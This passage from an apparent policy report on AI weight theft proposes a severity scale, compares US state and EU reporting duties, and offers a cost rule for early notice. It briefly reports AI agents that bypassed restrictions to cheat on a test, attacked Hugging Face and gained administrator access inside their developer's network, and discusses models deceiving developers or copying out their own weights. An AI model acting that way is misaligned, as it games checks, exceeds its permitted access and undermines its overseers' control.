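8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". The researchers applied the rules to ten documented incidents to see at what point they would have triggered a response, and varied the details to see which changes altered the answer.

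| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; seeding of AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
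| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

None of the ten cases was a theft of weights, so the exercise did not test the rule on weights against a real theft. The closest case was the exposed database, which security researchers got into in under three minutes, obtaining about 1.5 million authentication tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated its actual harm at 2 to 3 and its potential harm at 4 to 5, and it triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion.

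The argument for escalating weight theft immediately doesn't depend on a test. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before anyone confirms harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the work, Gomez and Machado point out that a developer whose weights have been stolen is unlikely to see any harm that follows. By the time someone else reports it, it may be too late to act.

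This argument is convincing for a dangerous model, but the rule covers all weight exfiltration. Read literally, it would also require an international response if someone stole an encrypted file but not its key, or leaked a model weaker than those anyone can download. The LLaMA leak would be a good test, because it was real, public and irreversible, but a model of that strength would add very little today. The rule would work better if it applied only to usable copies of models above a stated level of capability.

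The study is also small, and its authors acknowledge that other assessors might resolve some of the judgement calls differently.

### An illustrative four-level scale

A scale for weights can use decision rules instead of points. The one proposed here is an illustration, not an existing standard. The developer answers the questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Do the records exclude a usable copy, or is the copy encrypted with its key safe? Level 1.
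2. Could the holder do the same dangerous things with a model that its developer deliberately published? Level 2.
3. Is the only evidence an exposure, with no specific sign of copying? Level 2, or Level 3 if the developer failed to keep records it had promised to keep.
4. Are all the holders known and trustworthy, and have they deleted their copies? Level 2.
5. Is the copy public, are its holders passing it on, or does one of them have the means and apparent intention to cause mass casualties? Level 4.
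6. If none of these applies, Level 3.

A control failure that gave nobody a path to the weights gets no severity level. The developer records it internally, as a refinery does with Tier 3 and 4 events. For other events, the developer reports the level together with the finding, for example "Level 3, suspected".

The cap in the third question comes from INES, which limits the level of events without actual consequences. On its own, the cap would favour developers that keep no logs, since they would rarely find a specific sign of copying. Adding a level for missing records removes most of that advantage. INES assessors can similarly add a level for poor procedures.

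The following five cases show how the rules work. Four of them involve a two-terabyte model that exploits software flaws better than any published model.

| Case | Deciding rule | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the dangerous model works for 40 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| A state agency steals an encrypted copy, and the key is safe | 1 | 1 |
| A three-year-old model, weaker than published ones, appears on a public forum | 2 | 2 |
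| One criminal group holds a readable copy of the dangerous model | 6 | 3 |
| The group publishes that copy | 5 | 4 |

The brief exposure is Level 1 only because the store's connection limits how much of the file could have left in 40 minutes. If the connection carries at most one gigabit per second, that is no more than 300 gigabytes, or 15% of the file. A read-only link wouldn't let an outsider compress the file first. If the link had worked for six hours, up to 2.7 terabytes could have left, which is more than the whole model. With no specific sign of copying, that exposure would be Level 2, or Level 3 if the developer had broken its promise to keep logs.

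INES assessors count the independent layers of protection that remain, and a developer could do the same for an encrypted file in the hands of a state agency. Level 1 is reasonable if the key is in a dedicated device that needs two people to open it, but Level 2 would be fairer if only one administrator's password protects the key. The case must stay open either way, because theft of the key would immediately raise it to Level 3 or 4.

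The old model stays at Level 2 even though it has spread as far as a file can. INES has a similar ceiling for weak sources. A transport accident involving an industrial radiography source can never be rated above Level 4, even if someone takes the source and mishandles it.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the most debatable, because one competent criminal group might do more damage than thousands of curious people who download a model and lose interest. Publication still deserves the higher level because it leaves the criminals with their copy, gives everyone else one too, and ends any realistic hope of recovery. Loss to a single holder can reach Level 4 under the fifth question, but only if there is evidence that the holder intends to kill on a large scale. Loss to an extortion gang would normally stay at Level 3.

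### Why adding up ranks misleads

A tempting alternative is to rank each factor from 1 to 4 and add the ranks. Three of the cases might then look like this:

| Case | Capability | Usability | Holder | Spread | Difficulty of recovery | Sum | Sum using 1, 3, 9, 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 109 |
| Dangerous model, one criminal group | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 73 |
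| Encrypted dangerous model, state agency | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 83 |

The obsolete model is rated the worst event because its high ranks for spread and recovery offset its lack of dangerous capabilities. The encrypted file, which nobody can run, scores only one point less than a working copy held by criminals.

The last column replaces ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 3, 9 and 27. The order within each factor stays the same, but the encrypted file now has a worse total than the working copy. Ranks record only which of two things is greater, not by how much, so both sets of numbers are equally legitimate and the totals depend on an arbitrary choice. Adding the factors would make sense if they were all measured in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, but nobody has those figures for stolen weights.

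The American Petroleum Institute scores a Tier 1 event by adding up points from five categories, with levels of 1, 3, 9 and 27 points in each. An employee's death scores 9 points. Fire damage of $10 million also scores 9, and an evacuation of less than three hours adds 1 more, for a total of 10, so a fire that hurts nobody can score higher than a death. The institute warns that a higher score doesn't make an event "worse". The warning is sensible, but a busy official comparing a 10 with a 9 will probably ignore it.

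A reasonable argument for adding scores across categories is that several moderate effects can amount to a severe one. In Gomez and colleagues' assessment, the deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users each scored Level 3 in several categories but never Level 4 in any, and the framework had no way to combine categories. They nevertheless report that both incidents escalated on severity once individual cases were grouped. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the assessors may have relied on their overall sense of how bad the incidents were.

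An explicit rule handles combinations better than a total score. DORA's "two or more thresholds" rule is crude, because media coverage counts as much as 100,000 affected clients, but it lets anyone see which effects made the incident major, which a total of 15 would not. For weights, a developer could raise an event by one level when the same fault has caused two exposures within six months.

A weakness of decision rules is that a small difference can change an event's level. If a published model is almost as good at exploiting flaws as the stolen one, the answer to the second question may determine whether the event is Level 2 or Level 4. The developer should therefore state which answer was close and what level the opposite answer would have given.

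### Capability ratings age

The second question compares the stolen model with published ones, so its answer changes as published models improve. A theft that was Level 3 one year may be Level 2 the next, even if nothing has happened to the copy. By then the copy adds little to what anyone can already do, but the damage the holder did in the meantime still counts.

It would help to record both an event's current severity level and the highest level it has reached. The developer can use the current level to decide how much effort to spend on the case now, and the highest level to judge how serious the failure was. If the developer kept only the current level, it could improve its record by investigating slowly.

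The comparison has to exclude the stolen copy and any model trained from it. Otherwise, publishing a dangerous stolen model would cut the severity from Level 4 to Level 2, because a public model with the same abilities would then exist. Models available only through a company's interface shouldn't count either, since the company can screen requests and close accounts.

The developer should compare the models on the dangerous tasks it named before the theft, not on general exams. Each rating needs the test date and the name of the published model used for comparison, so that someone else can repeat the tests.

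Ratings can also rise, because better software for running agents or cheap further training may bring out abilities that the developer's original tests missed. A model rated harmless may need reassessment if researchers later find that a similar model can do something dangerous.

### Rating a loss before anyone knows the holder

The scale's fourth and fifth questions depend on who has the copy, which the developer often can't find out for weeks. Authorities need a severity level most at the beginning, so waiting would defeat its purpose. The IAEA recommends issuing a provisional rating when details are missing, then a final rating that explains any difference. It encourages countries to share information about events at Level 2 and above within 24 hours if possible. DORA similarly lets firms estimate the number of affected clients when they can't determine it.

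INES assessors usually base the provisional level on what has happened so far. This works less well for weights because the developer may not know what has happened, so it needs a fixed assumption instead. If there is a specific sign that someone copied a dangerous model, the developer should assume that the holder is competent and untrustworthy, but not that the copy is public, which makes the provisional level 3. Starting at Level 4 would put almost every suspected theft of a dangerous model in the top level, and authorities could no longer tell from the level which models had become public.

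Each provisional level should carry its date, the evidence behind it, the assumptions and the date of the next review. A hypothetical record might read as follows:

| Date | Evidence | Level and finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2027 | An intruder's account read the whole file, and the network records are missing | Level 3, suspected |
| May 11, 2027 | Scheduled review: the cloud provider's records show 600 gigabytes going to an unknown server | Level 3, suspected |
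| June 2, 2027 | Police find a readable copy on a criminal group's server | Level 3, confirmed |
| August 20, 2027 | Another member of the group posts the model online | Level 4, confirmed |
| August 20, 2028 | Scheduled review: a deliberately published model matches it on the named tasks | Level 2, confirmed (highest: Level 4) |

The severity level should be revised without waiting for the scheduled review if, for example, a key is stolen, a public copy appears or someone holding a copy is identified. Lowering the level should require new evidence, such as recovered network records that rule out a usable copy. A few months with no sign of the weights aren't enough, because a careful thief would keep them hidden.

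People may remember the provisional level even after it is corrected, and a developer that expects this will be tempted to start low. Fixing the assumption about the holder in advance makes that harder, since the developer can't assume a harmless holder to get a better rating. The developer can still dispute whether there was a specific sign of copying, so an auditor should be able to check its answer against the logs.

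## Reporting duties: which events count and when the deadline starts

A developer could rate the theft of its weights at Level 3 and still have no legal duty to tell anyone. The law's reporting trigger determines when a developer must notify an authority. The original texts in California and New York would have required a report when a theft made serious harm more likely. The laws since adopted in those states and Illinois require one only after someone has died or been injured.

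### From added risk to actual injury

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill's list of events that could raise this risk included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights, and the critical failure of a technical or administrative control.

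This trigger was broad enough to cover a breach, unauthorised access or exfiltration. "Inadvertent release" would have covered an accidental posting, and "escape" presumably meant a model copying itself out. The risk condition excluded trivial cases, much as a severity level would. For example, stealing a model weaker than those anyone can download would hardly make mass casualties more likely.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group to design a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used the same list of events involving weights but changed the condition slightly, requiring the event to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased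 risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The theft of a dangerous model would probably have met this test, although a developer might have argued that the theft was evidence only of poor security.

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) divides into four categories:

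- Weights: unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury".
- Catastrophe: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control: a frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

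Only the deception category applies before there is evidence of injury or damage. A developer might have to report at once if a model tricked its staff and copied out its own weights, but would have nothing to report after a human thief copied the same file until somebody was hurt.

The harm condition fits poorly with the act's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports help the government respond to emerging advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". It did not explain there why incidents in the weights category should be reportable only after an injury.

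Secondary accounts of the harm condition differ, probably because SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code, where the weights category requires death or bodily injury. The act also added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code, and the definition there includes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition only helps decide which employees the protections cover, so it doesn't oblige a developer to report a theft, even if stealing valuable weights counts as a loss of property.

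New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it largely along California's lines. She had proposed a 15-day deadline that applied only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline and secured a duty to report on reasonable belief, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same weights category as SB 53 and no longer includes the pre-harm trigger for weights.

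Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) report that all three state laws define a critical safety incident identically.

### The duties side by side

The table also includes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

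| Text | Event involving weights | Harm condition | Deadline | Starting point | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape | Demonstrably higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (original) | As in SB 1047 | Demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours | As in SB 1047 | Attorney General, and the homeland security and emergency services division |
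| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (amended) | As in SB 53 | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
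| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Learning of the incident | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | None stated for the breach itself | 5 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The information on who receives reports in Illinois comes from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the deadline's starting point comes from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

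As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of these state laws in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. The amended RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

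All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California and New York, whoever trained the model or started training it has the duty to report. A company that only hosts the weights has no such duty, even if they are stolen from its servers. The developer therefore depends on its hosting contract to learn of the theft.

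The penalties are also modest. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the original RAISE Act. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither state's civil penalties apply to them.

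### When the clock starts

A harm condition narrows the reporting duty and also delays the deadline. Suppose a developer discovers on February 1, 2027 that a criminal group has copied its most dangerous model. On September 14, someone uses the copy to attack a hospital, injuring patients. On November 1, the police tell the developer that the attackers used its model.

| Text | Report due |
|---|---|
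| SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, had either applied | February 4 |
| EU Code of Practice, if the breach alone is enough | February 6 |
| Amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | November 4 |
| SB 53 | November 16 |

The nine months between the developer discovering the theft and learning of the injuries matter much more here than the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline. The developer may never learn of the injuries.

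Each state law also has a 24-hour rule for emergencies. In California and New York, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident has put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover the theft of a dangerous model until the theft has injured someone, because only then does the theft become a critical safety incident. The rule would apply if one person had been hurt and others were still in danger. A developer that expected the first injury could call the police, but the rule wouldn't require it.

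New York's "reasonable belief" standard lowers the certainty a developer needs, but here too the belief has to cover every part of a critical safety incident, including the death or injury. A developer that is certain of a theft but has no reason to think anyone is hurt doesn't have to report.

Reasonable belief is still a better starting point for the deadline than a determination, because a developer that wanted more time could delay its determination by continuing to investigate. New York's text gives both starting points, joined by "or", and a developer might claim that it can choose the later one. The more sensible reading is that the earlier one counts, since otherwise the reasonable-belief clause would have almost no effect. California's "discovering" is vaguer. It could mean when an alarm goes off or when staff confirm what caused it, which can be weeks later.

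### The EU's five-day deadline

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
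- infringement of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The theft of weights is not on this list. But Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for the general duty, gives developers five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches expressly include the exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself. The other deadlines are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

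The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration but relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident, so it's unclear whether exfiltration is reportable in itself or only when it also leads to one of the harms listed in that definition. The broader reading fits the Code better, because a breach that had already killed someone would be reportable anyway. But a voluntary code can't change the Act, and a developer that hasn't signed the Code could insist on the statutory definition.

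Two phrases in Article 3(49) reduce the conflict. The definition covers incidents that "indirectly" lead to harm, which could include a theft that leads to harm months later. Losing a secret file worth hundreds of millions of dollars might also count as "serious harm to property" in itself. Neither argument is certain to succeed, but a developer that has signed the Code would be wise to report a confirmed exfiltration within five days without waiting for harm.

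### The case for reporting theft before harm

Arnold and Llerena make the most direct case against the American harm conditions. They argue that if developers have to report only deaths and enormous damage, governments will learn little from the reports that they wouldn't already know. They want the highest-concern events, "like model theft or loss of control", to be reportable even if nobody has been harmed.

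They also argue that current laws expect a developer to know whether an event reveals greater danger before reporting it. A developer often can't tell without an investigation, which reporting is meant to start. They accept that only a narrow set of events should trigger heavy disclosure duties. But they think a wide range of events could justify the reports that the state laws require, which contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies.

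Their main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Writing in July 2026, they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under any of the three definitions, of which only California's was in force. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur, so they tested the deception category part by part:

| Part of the definition | Arnold and Llerena's assessment |
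|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possibly. The agents bypassed restrictions to cheat on a test, but they may simply have used every available means |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably yes. The test was meant to elicit hacking skill, not an attack on a real company |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest part to satisfy, given limited financial damage and no injuries |

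OpenAI has since disclosed that the agents later gained administrator access inside its own network. That strengthens the argument that they subverted OpenAI's controls, but it doesn't show whether they used deception or whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

The weights category would not have required a report even if the agents had copied OpenAI's unreleased model to a server abroad, because nobody was hurt.

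Arnold and Llerena's proposal doesn't define "model theft", so whoever drafts the law would have to. If the term covers only proven theft by an intruder, it excludes leaks by employees and every case in which the records are missing. A reporting duty triggered by the finding "suspected" would cover both.

### The case for narrow triggers

In the first days after an intrusion, even a short report takes time from the people trying to stop it, because they are also the ones who understand what happened. Lawyers will also want to check every sentence before it goes out. Arnold and Llerena concede that rapid reporting can interfere with the response, and SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies.

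A broad trigger will also produce mostly false alarms, as a presumption of loss would, and these could make the few notices of real thefts easy to miss.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because even an unfounded suspicion of theft can hurt a developer if it becomes public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws and require their annual public reports to be anonymised and aggregated. Anonymity may still offer little protection, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and journalists will quickly start guessing which one was involved if a state reports a single incident in a year.

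A report can also help the next intruder if it describes how the last one reached the weights and the developer hasn't fixed the flaw. California's legislature found in SB 53 that disclosed reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". SB 53 exempts the reports from records requests, but that doesn't protect them from a spy who breaks into the agency's computers. Each extra recipient adds another place to attack, and a theft could eventually require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

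It is also unclear what a state emergency office would do with such a report. It can send ambulances to a chemical spill, but it can't get a copied file back. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use to an agency with limited authority, and that states often lack expertise in national security. They conclude that states should share reports with the federal government and others who can act on them. SB 53 allows this, though officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

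These are good reasons to keep reports short, secure and few, but much weaker reasons to wait until someone is injured before requiring one. A report about an injury is just as burdensome, and it is less useful because it comes later.

### A simple cost rule

The trade-off fits in one line. A report is worth making when:

probability of loss × value of early notice > cost of reporting

The value of early notice is the harm it prevents, not the whole harm from the theft. Suppose the theft of a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and an early warning would reduce that by 1%, because other companies replace their keys and hospitals fix their software. The notice is then worth $100 million. If a report costs $50,000, the threshold is:

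$50,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 0.0005 = 0.05%

With these invented figures, a developer should report if the chance that it has lost the weights is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. In the earlier example where a good alarm did not go off, the chance of loss was still 0.4%, eight times this threshold, so the developer should report that intrusion too.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Value of early notice | Cost of reporting | Report if the probability of loss exceeds |
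|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50,000 | 0.05% |
| $100 million | $5,000 | 0.005% |
| $1 million | $50,000 | 5% |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | Never worth reporting |

The last row might describe an obsolete model, whose theft wouldn't need to be reported even if it were certain. The reporting trigger should therefore take the model's capability into account, as it did in SB 1047.

The same formula can account for the objections to broad triggers. If one report in a hundred leaks and each leak helps another attacker do $20 million of damage, the average report costs an extra $200,000. The threshold then rises fivefold, to 0.25%. On these figures, protecting the reports from leaks matters more than reducing the paperwork.

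False alarms make each notice less valuable. At a threshold of 0.05%, notices that only just qualify would include 1,999 false alarms for each real theft, and officials would soon stop treating them as urgent. If that cut the value of each notice to $10 million, the threshold would rise to 0.5%. The small number of frontier developers limits this problem, but false alarms are still a reason to set the trigger higher than the first calculation suggests.

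Developers shouldn't apply the formula case by case. A developer bears most of the burden of reporting, while other people get most of the benefit, so its own calculation would usually favour not reporting. It would also be estimating the probability itself. The formula is more useful to legislators, who can use it to decide which observable facts should trigger a report. One such fact is that an account read the weights without permission, which an auditor can check afterwards.

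### An early notice and a full report

Letting developers report in stages would remove much of the disagreement about the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, when reporting quickly would interfere with the response, and a thorough report after the event. The EU Code similarly calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California and New York let a developer amend its first report but don't require it to.

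A two-stage rule for weights could work as follows. It is a suggestion, not an existing law.

1. Early notice: the developer notifies one authority within 24 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that someone read or moved the weights without permission. No one needs to have been harmed.
2. Full report: the developer submits its evidence, finding and severity level within 30 days of the early notice, or an interim report if the investigation is still open.

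The developer should keep the early notice to one page. It should include the model's name, its most dangerous tested abilities, the provisional finding and level, whether the intruder still has access, and a contact who can be reached by phone at night. The developer should leave out where the weights are stored, who holds the keys and how the intruder got in, unless other companies need those details to protect themselves. It should send the notice through a channel set up in advance, because an intruder may be reading its email.

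Suppose the model is two terabytes, exploits software flaws better than any published model, and still works when compressed to 400 gigabytes.

| Hours after the alarm | What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm shows that an engineer's account has read the whole weight file | Locks the account and looks for an innocent explanation |
| 3 | The engineer was asleep, and the login came from an unfamiliar address | Starts the 24-hour clock |
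| 6 | Network records show 480 gigabytes going to a rented server abroad | Rates the event Level 3, suspected |
| 8 | The authority's duty officer answers the phone | Gives the early notice, 19 hours before the deadline |
| 14 | The authority warns other developers, and one finds the same address in its logs | Shares technical details with that developer through the authority |
| 40 | Police abroad secure the server and find a readable copy that runs | Changes the finding to confirmed and updates the notice |
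| 728 (30 days after the notice) | Investigators have traced the stolen login to a contractor | Submits the full report |

Because of the early notice, a second company finds the intruder before losing anything, and the police reach the server before the thief wipes it. Neither would be likely if the authority first heard about the theft after an injury. But the thief could already have made another copy, so the developer would still have to treat the weights as lost.

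SB 1047 would have required a report by hour 75, assuming the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The EU Code, under its broader reading, would require one by hour 123. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law would require no report during the 30 days unless somebody had been killed or injured.

Counting the deadline from hour 3 also works better than the alternatives. Counting from the alarm would give developers less time to rule out harmless mistakes, such as an engineer running an approved test from the wrong account. Waiting for a determination that a usable copy had left would delay the start to hour 40, more than a day after the second developer needed the warning.

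If the traffic at hour 6 had turned out to be a routine backup, and the login had come from the engineer's new phone, the developer would have had no reason to file, with 21 hours left before the deadline. If the developer had learned this on the second day, it would have withdrawn the notice. The false alarm would have cost $5,000 for a phone call and a page of text, which is tolerable.

### Near misses

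Some events don't justify immediate notification but are still worth knowing about. Examples include a public link to the weights that closes before anyone could have copied a useful amount, and a server whose outbound limit was off for a month without exposing the weights. Refineries record such near misses, and Gomez and colleagues include them in their framework for international escalation. Neither California nor New York requires developers to report them.

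A quarterly list would be enough for most near misses. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could attach a table of near misses that gives the cause and duration of each and how they found it. If four companies reported the same faulty storage setting, that would suggest the cloud provider's defaults need changing, even if each case was minor. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymise and aggregate reports so that nobody is punished for finding problems, an approach that suits near misses well.

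Exposures with the finding "cannot be ruled out" are harder to classify. For a dangerous model, even a small chance of loss would meet the cost rule, so the developer should give early notice of these too. For other models, including the event in the quarterly list should be enough, provided the developer moves it to the urgent channel if a specific sign of copying appears.

New York may be able to try some of this without another statute. The amended RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". A rule on suspected weight theft or near misses seems to fit that wording, although a developer could object that the office was using it to avoid the harm condition the legislature had just adopted. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to certain definitions every year, but only those that determine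 which models and developers the state's act covers. Changing what counts as a critical safety incident would probably need a new bill.
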